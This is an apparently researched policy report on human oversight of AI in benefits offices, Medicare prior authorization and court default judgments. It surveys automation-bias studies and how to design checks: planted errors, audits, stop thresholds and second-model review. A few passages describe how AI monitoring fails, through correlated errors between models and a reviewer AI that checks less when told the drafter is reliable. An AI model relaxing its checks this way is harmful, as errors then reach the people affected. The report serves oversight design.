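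Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes the letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to make an initial decision within three. The Arizona company had not sent any letters. In Washington, providers complained of blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned the pattern of denials. Ohio's online portal missed its opening date, even after an extension.

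The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility. The Arizona company blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical reviews. Even if that is true, patients could still have been left waiting for results. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

These records are stronger evidence of poor administration than of inaccurate AI. They do not establish how often the software's assessment was wrong, or whether patients lost care they needed. They do show a gap in the human check, because a clinician who reviews every denial can catch a bad medical judgment but may miss an undecided case or an unsent letter.

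The companies also have a financial incentive to deny requests, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this protects only patients who appeal. If a company wrongly denies 100 requests and ten of the patients appeal and win, it still gets paid for the other 90. CMS also reduces payments to companies that score badly on quality, which partly offsets the incentive. Even so, an office that hires a contractor to check claims would do better to pay for each accurate review, whatever its result.

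The trial is due to run until the end of 2031. In June, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a ban on funding it, but Congress let it continue under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

Two older rule-based systems did much more damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work in the second half, the calculation gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. They therefore seemed to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. The software did the sums correctly but the method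 was wrong, so testing the software against its specification would not have found the error.

Starting in 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, in many cases without human review. When the state re-examined about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it reversed 93% of them. Among findings with some human involvement, about 44% were wrong. The cases staff worked on may have differed from the fully automated ones, so the gap between the two rates does not measure the effect of human involvement, but that involvement did not make the findings reliable.

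General-purpose AI would not repeat these exact faults unless somebody gave it the same bad rule. But it could apply a bad rule just as widely and write each person a more convincing explanation.

### Faults that recur

Warnings often came early. In April 2020, before the department had fully introduced its death-benefit system, an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Staff closed the report the same month without changing anything, because they thought the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement. Auditors were still finding similar faults in late 2025. The blood-pressure project's own documents recorded unreliable sheets by January 2022, yet managers did not question the later result of 100% accuracy. An office could avoid this by letting staff close a reported fault only after someone outside the project has looked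 at a few recent cases and approved the closure.

Agencies also expanded their systems before they knew how well the systems worked. In January 2023, the department confirmed that its contractor had found errors on every blood-pressure sheet the contractor reviewed. By then, automation covered 56 more diagnostic codes and eight offices. Some of that expansion may have been reasonable, since a fault in one search need not affect another, but the department had no reliable accuracy figure to base the decision on.

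Reviewers tended to concentrate on the main decision and neglect the paperwork around it. Medicare required a clinician to review denials, and the department's reviewers checked whether a grant was correct, but many of the faults were in the letters. The letter is often the only part of the process that the person waiting sees, and they need it to know what to correct or whether to appeal.

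## Whether human checkers catch the errors

Raters in Boise had instructions to search the records behind every summary sheet, yet at least one apparently relied on the sheet alone. Psychologists have studied such lapses for decades, including in aviation long before AI reached offices. They understand fairly well how checks fail but agree much less about how often, because the results depend heavily on who is checking and what they can see.

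### How checking fails

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. A clerk who approved the misread date in Elena Ortiz's benefit claim with the form open on the screen would be making an error of commission. If the software had highlighted her address as doubtful and the clerk had checked only that, missing the date would be an error of omission.

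When an AI highlights parts of a document, checkers can miss problems in the rest. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that searching through text or images tires people, who may then look only at what the AI has marked. Having the AI withhold its doubtful answers does not fully solve this. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this approach led to less harm overall but more false negatives, real problems that go undetected.

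Attention also falls when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose software gets 100 of every 1,000 records wrong and a clerk catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20. A better version gets only five wrong, but the clerk has stopped expecting errors and catches one, leaving four. The public is better off with the new version, even though the clerk now catches only 20% of the errors. But when a faulty update arrives, a manager may still count on the clerk to catch 80%.

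Many checkers have too little time. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, says people who oversee algorithms are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Loss of skill is the slowest failure to develop. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion warning that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. A clerk who has only approved extracted dates for three years may read difficult handwriting less well than before, and a new recruit may never learn to read it. The office would then have weaker checkers and nobody to do the work by hand if it had to switch the system off. This is plausible, but the experiments described below each lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show how quickly skills decline.

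### Four minutes for a debt case

The most useful evidence for courts comes from debt buyers' lawsuits in the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States. Debt buyers are companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue to collect them. Defendants respond in only about 6% of the court's debt cases. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which may let it take part of the defendant's wages. With nobody disputing the claim, the court's own check is the defendant's main protection.

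Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request and have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The files in the study averaged 55 pages, which would allow about four seconds a page.

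The team audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted judgment. A lawyer trained law students to apply written guidelines, and the students took about 14 minutes a case. Three students reviewed each case independently, and their majority view became the reference answer.

- 4% of the cases had major defects, such as a debt too old to sue over, and the court should have refused judgment.
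- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.
- 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before getting a judgment.

The 4% is based on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. At 4%, 30,000 requests would lead to about 1,200 people a year being ordered to pay when the court should have refused. This estimate is rough because the audit covered only debt buyers, and other creditors may file better or worse papers.

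For 92 of the cases, the team had sampled requests for judgment regardless of whether the court had granted them. The court had granted all 92, including six with major defects. The court's staff had no AI to defer to, and in this small sample they caught none of those six.

### An assistant that quotes the file

The team worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant on GPT-4.1, now an old model. It covers seven requirements, each broken into smaller questions. For each question, software searches the file for the four or ten most relevant pages, and the model picks out the quotes and tables it needs. Ordinary software then looks for each quote in the original file, replaces the model's copy with the exact text, and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation citing the quotes. The reviewer can click on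 a citation to see the page, usually with the passage highlighted.

This prevents the assistant from quoting text that is not in the file. The assistant can still cite the wrong passage, or miss a later page that contradicts the right one.

The team tested the assistant on 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, the students went to separate rooms, some with the assistant and some without. Both groups had the same files, the same checklist and up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

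With the assistant, average accuracy on a requirement rose 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Students also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, which saved about a minute and a half per case.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and debt not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
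| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Unbroken record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy gains are statistically clear only for the first three rows. Those tasks all involve searching many pages for one fact, which is slow to find but quick to confirm. Checking who has owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the assistant saved less time on it.

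### What the students added to the AI

The AI alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Its accuracy averaged about 93%, and students working with it scored only one percentage point higher, a difference that is not statistically significant. A supporter of full automation could fairly question whether the students were needed.

Worledge and colleagues report that the students corrected most of the AI's mistakes, but the students must also have overruled it when it was right. About 73 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong. If students corrected more than half of those, at most 36 errors remained, yet about 63 of every 1,000 final answers were wrong. Students must therefore have introduced roughly 27 or more of these errors by changing correct recommendations.

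On most requirements, a few students also over-relied on the recommendations, accepting a wrong one in a case that an unaided student had judged correctly. The gains from following good recommendations were larger than these losses.

The accuracy figures also don't show which errors the students avoided. In 11 of the 204 reviews in each group, the court should have refused judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of these and aided students nine. In the other 193 reviews, unaided students wrongly found a major defect about 35 times, and aided students about 17 times. So for major defects, the assistant mainly reduced mistaken objections to sound claims. That saves a court work and is fair to the companies, but it does little for defendants.

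The assistant helped defendants more when students checked the amounts. Aided students caught 17 of the 18 cases where the company asked for more than it had originally claimed, while unaided students caught 11. But aided students also raised more false objections, so accuracy on this requirement barely changed, and an office that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the assistant didn't help.

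The team also tested whether the AI treated defendants differently by race or gender. It replaced the names in 155 cases with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women, and ran each case eight times. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This is reassuring about names, but addresses and spending patterns can also reveal someone's background. The test covered only the AI's recommendations, and people may check a recommendation more or less closely depending on who the defendant is.

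### From the classroom to the court

The students were new to debt cases, while court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. Experience might help staff notice a bad recommendation, or it might make them quicker to approve a file that looks familiar.

Conditions in the trial were also better than in the court. Students without AI, who had a checklist and up to ten minutes, rejected eight of 11 seriously defective cases, while the court had rejected none of six. The numbers are small, and the students also rejected sound cases too readily. Even so, the gap between these students and the court is much wider than the gap between students with and without AI. A court that gave its staff a checklist and more time might catch many bad claims without buying anything.

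Most courts don't have time for a thorough review without the assistant, so it looks more valuable there. Judging by the average times, students needed almost six minutes for the seven requirements without the assistant and a little over four with it. Students using the assistant did a fairly thorough review in about the time the court already spends on a poor one.

The trial does not show whether checkers would stay alert over time. Each student used the assistant for only a few hours, and it made a mistake in about half the cases, which may have been often enough to keep them alert. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, so staff would see errors less often, and they would be checking for months. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which should provide much better evidence.

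### Weaker checking among online workers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less encouraging, based partly on a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues paid online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person checked the figures for ten tables. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

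The task is close to checking an extracted form, and the kind of error made a large difference.

| Error in the suggestion | Share caught | Similar error on a benefit form |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% | Two digits swapped in a case number |
| Real figure from the wrong row or column | 77% | Date of birth entered as the date of injury |
| Figure that breaks the written rules | 31% | Income that the rules exclude |

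People missed more than two-thirds of the errors that they could catch only by understanding the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Comparing two numbers is much easier than judging whether a number belongs there at all. A clerk who reliably catches typing errors may therefore be poor at noticing when the model has misapplied the office's rules.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment to show that people correct AI less when correcting takes effort. Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This made them more reluctant to reject suggestions, right or wrong, so they let more errors through but also changed fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other workers.

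Attitudes to AI mattered more. People sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked it accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, though it was worth only 75 pence. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with fixed views about AI, or may have judged each table afresh.

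Explanations from the AI do not reliably help checkers catch errors. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people made a guess, saw a language model's answer and tended to move towards it. Those who also saw the model's arguments did better when its answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate overall. A checker can criticise an argument but can also be persuaded by it. If the AI instead quotes the file, the checker can compare the quote with the page.

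However, people do not always show automation bias. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A benefits clerk might similarly check a fraud flag less carefully when it fits the clerk's prejudice. Testing only the software, as the Los Angeles team did with defendants' names, would not reveal this.

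### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are unable to do the oversight the policies require. He concludes that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable and shift the blame for the results onto front-line staff.

Adding a human checker can persuade an agency to buy an unreliable tool without making the tool much safer. Suppose a benefits office tests a tool that gets 5% of payment dates wrong, and the manager won't buy it without a checker. The supplier suggests having a clerk approve each form, so the office buys the tool and allows the clerk 30 seconds per form. The clerk catches a few of the errors. When a claimant loses a year of payments, the office can blame the clerk, who is on record as having approved the date.

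Policymakers still rely on human checkers to catch AI errors. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also relies on human oversight, but it sets no standard for how many errors the overseer must catch.

In the Los Angeles trial, students with time and evidence corrected most of the AI's mistakes, which counts against Green's claim that people can't do the job. The trial doesn't address his argument about legitimacy, because a court could cite the trial to justify buying an assistant, then give its staff one minute per case instead of four. Green's argument also applies to human review without an algorithm. Attorneys had reviewed the requests in Los Angeles, which gave the court false assurance because the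 bad ones still passed.

### People who know the work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. Of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche compared, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find the bias tested experts on work like their own. A few studies of experts on realistic tasks did find it, but their evidence was much weaker.

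Because of this pattern, an office should be cautious about applying Beck and colleagues' percentages to its own staff. The pattern does not prove that expertise protects against bias, because the studies' tasks also differed in difficulty, and many studies that found bias asked people to predict the future. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts the system was meant for. Clerical checking also differs from expert judgment, because a doctor may care a great deal about one diagnosis, while a clerk checking the four-hundredth address of the day may not be much more engaged than an online worker.

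Kahn and colleagues made a more direct comparison, between 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. The cadets were asked to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages include rounds where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

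The cadets had more training in decision-making and knew more about AI than the public, but they were also better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds compared with the public's 52%. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. It also required everyone to answer before seeing any advice, which Ziadeh and Knoche associate with more appropriate use of AI. A clerk who receives a form with the fields already filled in sees the AI's answers before forming their own. And since people could change an answer only after receiving advice, the experiment did not test errors of omission.

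However, the cadets rejected correct advice in about 44% of cases, almost the same as the public's 45%. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An office that tells its staff the new software has passed rigorous tests may lead them to stop checking its output.

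Professionals also need the AI to be accurate. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of queues for US food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

### What separates good checks from bad

The three main experiments differ in several ways at once, so their results can't be ranked as if only the people had changed.

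| | Checkers | What they could compare | How often the AI was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | Trained law students | Quotes linked to the file | About 7% of recommendations | Corrected most of the AI's errors |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | A table on the same screen | Four of the last seven suggestions | Caught 31% to 82%, depending on the error |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | A picture and a guide | About half of the advice | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |

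Whether checkers catch an error seems to depend most on the kind of question they have to answer. They do well on questions they can settle by looking in one place, such as whether the date on the screen matches the date on page 3, but badly when they have to apply a rule or notice that something is missing. Beck and colleagues found a wide gap in how well the same people did on these two kinds of task, so differences in motivation or training can't explain it.

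Evidence that is quick to check also helps. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the original text, but a summary makes that text easy to skip, as seems to have happened with the blood-pressure sheets.

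Time probably matters a great deal, though none of these experiments reports the separate effect of a tighter time limit. The best evidence for this is the contrast between the Los Angeles court and the unaided students, who also had a checklist. Knowing the work and being somewhat sceptical of AI also appear to help, but a sceptical checker who overrules correct outputs creates new errors.

In all three experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than an office would accept in daily use. At 99.5% accuracy, a clerk would see one error in 200 outputs, and the table has no results on how many such errors people catch after six months. Until an office has measured how many errors its own staff catch, it should assume they catch a smaller share than the people in the experiments did.

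Even a well-designed citation doesn't show the reviewer conflicting evidence elsewhere in the file. Suppose page 2 of a debt case dates the last payment to December 2022, but an account statement on page 40 dates it to 2018. The assistant may cite page 2 and mark the time limit as met. A reviewer who checks only that citation will find the quote on the page and could approve a judgment on a debt that may be too old to collect.

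## Designing the human check

A checker can catch an error only in a file that he or she opens, so an office must first decide which files its checkers will open. It has three basic arrangements to choose from:

- Approval of every case: a person reviews each output before it takes effect.
- Exception review: people review only the cases that the system flags as doubtful, and the rest go through unchecked.
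- Sampling audit: everything goes through, and people later review a random selection in full to estimate the error rate.

Whether staff should check every case or only audit a sample depends on how much harm an error would do, whether the office could undo it, and whether the person affected would notice. If software puts a letter in the wrong team's inbox, that team can forward it, so a sampling audit is enough. A misread start date can cost a claimant a year of payments, and she may never know to ask for a correction. Staff should therefore check every start date before payments begin.

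The office should choose the type of human check separately for each action, because one system may extract a date, accept one form and send another back. Where the law requires a person to decide, the office has to have a person approve every case.

When people must approve every output, their approval can easily become a formality. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI systems, warns that reviewers start signing off without examining the evidence when they have too much work or the output reads fluently. It adds that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly used simulated conditions, which is also true of much of the evidence below. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which escalating only selected cases caught about 15% more real problems than blanket oversight, at the same rate of false alarms.

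### Deciding which cases are doubtful

Exception review works only if the cases the system flags contain most of the errors. Asking the model how confident it is in each answer is a poor way to find those cases, though it is the obvious one. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method for a Singapore bank on invoices and advertising order forms. If no more than 10% of the accepted fields could be wrong, the bank could use the models' stated confidence to accept between 0.1% and 7% of all fields automatically.

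The team then added software that checked whether the print was legible, whether ordinary text recognition found the same value, and whether the value was where that field usually appears on similar documents. The software also applied format rules and queried a second model. A small trained model combined these signals into a probability, and the team set the cut-off using documents with known answers. The bank could then accept 49% to 72% of fields, or 28% to 68% with a 5% error limit.

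Even a 5% error rate would be far too high for most courts and agencies, and a stricter limit would clear fewer fields. The test was also hard, since the two models got only 52% to 64% of fields right. The test is better evidence about which signals to use than about how much work an office could automate.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had GPT-4o read each invoice twice. The first time, he asked for each field by name, which encourages a model to fill blanks. The second time, he asked for a list of what the document contained. The model may have invented any value that appears only in the first reading. Kumar combined this comparison with measures of scan quality to sort the fields into confidence bands. In the top band, 99.1% of fields were right, compared with about 73% overall. The test set had only 267 fields, so an office would need to repeat the test on its own forms.

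A more accurate system is not always better at flagging its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For an office, that difference in staff time could matter more than the difference in accuracy.

The cut-off should depend on costs, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes for content moderation. Suppose a missed error takes ten hours to correct, and a ten-minute review finds 80% of errors. Reviewing a form is then worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above about 2%, because 10 minutes ÷ (600 minutes × 0.8) is 2.1%. If the error takes only one hour to correct, the cut-off rises to about 21%.

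### What the checker sees

The checker needs to see the source beside the answer. Links to the relevant passages helped students in the Los Angeles trial. For a form, the software can show a picture of the handwritten date next to the extracted one. Software can also score the trustworthiness of each field, as in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), so that a checker with 20 fields to review knows where to start. But checkers tend to neglect fields the software has not marked, so they should check the most important ones regardless of score.

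Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display for checking an AI agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An office choosing between screens should count the errors people catch with each one rather than ask which they prefer.

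The office can also hide the AI's answer until the checker has recorded his or her own. For a whole form, this would amount to entering the data by hand, but for one important field it takes little time. If typing a date takes ten seconds, 100,000 forms a year take about 280 hours. Software can compare the two dates and send any difference to a second person. The evidence for having the checker answer first is indirect, because everyone in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment answered before seeing advice, so it did not compare the two orders.

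The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides its software's assessment from staff in another way. New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance before their first payment, and a trained classifier estimates the risk of fraud. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive a mixture of high-risk requests and randomly chosen ones. They do not see a risk rating, and nobody tells them that a case came from a model. They therefore have less reason to assume that a claimant is dishonest.

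The department also uses the random cases to measure the model. It compares staff decisions on the two groups and calculates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests. An office using exception review could do the same by mixing some unflagged forms into the checkers' queue.

### Time, training and overruling the AI

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory to estimate how long a check should take. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5). Two minutes of checking would find 33% of errors, four minutes 55%, ten minutes 86% and twenty minutes 98%. Each extra minute adds less than the one before. The five-minute average is an assumption, but an office could estimate its own by timing staff on forms with known errors.

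In the same model, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less. But dealing with the extra errors leaves the office 33.5 minutes worse off.

Checking the AI's work also has to take much less time than doing the work by hand. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, two reviewers working without AI took an average of 2 and 1.4 minutes to answer twelve questions about a report. If clerks can enter a form that quickly, a four-minute check of the AI's entries wastes their time.

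Training should focus on the office's rules and on practice with wrong outputs. Warnings about automation bias are a weak safeguard. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review that found training and instructions had not prevented this bias.

Checkers also need to keep doing some of the work without AI. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After hospitals introduced AI detection, doctors working without it found a certain type of growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the only cause. Nuclear regulators already set a minimum amount of practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. An office could have each checker enter 50 forms a month by hand,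 which would also keep its human baseline up to date.

Overruling the AI should take no more effort than agreeing with it. In a study by Beck and colleagues, online workers rejected fewer suggestions, including wrong ones, when they had to supply the right figure themselves. A button that sends a doubtful form to a colleague would avoid this problem. If the office asks checkers for a reason when they reject an answer, it should sometimes ask for one when they accept an answer. Checkers also need enough authority to stop a case, and doing so should not count against them in meeting productivity targets.

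### Refusals and returned forms

An office can let software approve applications but not refuse them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to approve the eligibility part of routine applications. The software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal, according to IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026), a briefing note for its minister. For visitor records, an officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and can overturn the software's approval, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

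This rule protects applicants from an automatic refusal, but it does not ensure that approvals are correct. Officers may also treat an application less favourably because the software did not approve it. IRCC trains them not to, and says officers still approve most of the visitor records the software passes to them.

The equivalent rule for forms is that software may accept one, but a person must approve returning it, closing a claim or reducing a payment. If an office returns 5% of 100,000 forms a year and each check takes four minutes, checking the returns will take about 330 hours. Unclear cases should go to somebody with the authority to decide them, just as listing officers already refer doubtful cases to a judge.

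### Planting errors

An office can test whether checkers are still paying attention by giving them forms that contain known errors. Airports test X-ray screeners in this way. The software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real bag, and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain.

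Planted errors may also improve the checking itself. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The students also did the task with 50 extra displays, either mixed in or inserted halfway through. For about half of the students, all the extra displays had a T, and for the rest, only half did. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the extra ones were added, with almost no extra false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O and improved mainly on whichever letter the team had planted more often. So an office that plants only swapped digits should not expect its staff to get better at noticing missing pages.

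Letters on a screen are very different from benefit forms, and there is also contrary evidence. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image. Planted errors are still worth using as a measurement, even if they don't improve checkers' attention.

Errors planted to test human checkers have to be realistic. When researchers planted 100 errors in ten research papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), their first attempts were so obvious that leading models found them easily. To make harder ones, the team had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. An office should likewise remove a medical condition from some summaries and a page from some files.

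The score must include false alarms, because a checker who rejects everything catches every planted error. Gan and Gan suggest testing with both faulty and sound cases. If staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, so a few tests per person are not enough to judge any individual. It is fairer to tell staff that the office plants errors and to use the early results to improve the work. The planted forms should be copies of closed cases, so that a missed error cannot affect a claimant.

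*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes similar tests for staff who review AI agents' work at AI companies, and reports that nobody has yet published one. A court that published its own results would therefore do so before the companies that make the models.

### Audits, logs and complaints

Planted errors test how well checkers catch mistakes, but when checkers review only exceptions, someone also needs to check the forms they never see. IRCC selects a random sample of applications twice a week for full manual review, according to its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. The outside reviewers also warned that officers might be less careful if they knew the software had approved a case. Auditors should therefore review the original document before they see the software's answer. They should also read any letter the software sent. Reviewers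 at the Department of Veterans Affairs passed defective letters partly because their checklist barely covered letters.

A log of overrides takes little work to keep if the software records each change automatically. Suppose 2% of forms contain an error and staff normally catch 60% of those errors. A checker who reviews 1,000 forms should correct about 12, so one who corrects none probably isn't reading them. A sudden rise in corrections to one field may mean that a form or the model has changed. A low override rate can result from either good software or careless checking, so the office needs to plant errors to tell which.

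Complaints and appeals reveal some errors that all the earlier checks missed, and the office should record which step caused each error. But like the veterans' appeals, they arrive late and leave out people who do not object, so a fall in complaints is weak evidence that the system is improving.

### When to stop the system

Before launch, the office should write down which results would make it stop using the software. DWP planned to assess its advances model every quarter and decide each time whether it was still reasonable to use, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP also retrains the model after a "significant reduction in performance", but its public record gives no figure for how large that reduction must be.

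Suppose an office audits 125 automatically accepted forms a month and normally finds errors in 0.7% of them, or about one form. It could stop automatic acceptance in any month when the audit finds four or more forms with errors. By chance alone, this would happen about once in 80 months. But if the true error rate tripled, the audit would reach that threshold in only about 27% of months, so the fault could continue for half a year.

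A larger audit would detect a rise in errors sooner. With 500 forms a month and a limit of nine errors, false alarms would be about as rare, and the audit would detect a tripling in about 73% of months. At ten minutes a form, it would take 1,000 hours a year instead of 250. Some errors, such as closing a claim without authority, should stop the system the first time they occur.

An office can stop using the AI only if somebody can do the work by hand. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, the organisation with the best automated checker had let its staff stop practising. When that checker failed, the staff detected only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at an organisation with a worse checker. These figures are simulated, not measured, but they are a good reason to rehearse a shutdown. A less drastic response than stopping is to flag more forms for review until the office has found the fault.

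### A second AI as a checker

A second model can read the same form separately, and software can send any difference between the two answers to a person. This is quick and cheap. It catches errors that only one model makes, but models often get the same things wrong.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 items from medical papers. GPT-5.2's answer was wrong or incomplete for 56 items, and Gemini gave the full correct answer for only 11 of those. Comparing the two models' answers could still expose some of the other 45 errors if the answers differed, but not those where both models left out the same detail.

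Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

Comparing two models' answers catches far fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model makes errors on 2,000 of 100,000 forms. If the errors are unrelated, both models are wrong on only about 40 forms. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, the comparison misses 1,200 errors.

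Using another supplier may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between different companies' models as between models from the same company. Using another kind of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically to make judgments.

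*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found instead that different models caught surprisingly different errors in research papers. The different tasks may explain this. Models searching a long document for anything wrong may find different errors, but they may all misread an ambiguous handwritten 5. A second model is therefore probably more useful for finding omissions in a file, as in Shin's small trial, than for confirming a date that is hard to read.

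The second model should work from the original scan, because it can't correct the first model's errors if it sees only the transcript. It also should not receive reassuring information about the first model. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the AI drafting a brief made a tenth as many errors as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

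A second model is safest when used to add forms to the checkers' queue. Removing forms because the two models agree is reasonable only if the office audits the forms they agree on.

### An office with 100,000 forms a year

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 forms a year and its software makes a single error on 2,000 of them. If staff spend four minutes reviewing each form, the work takes about 6,670 hours a year, which requires roughly four full-time employees working 1,600 hours each. If they catch 60% of the errors, 800 remain.

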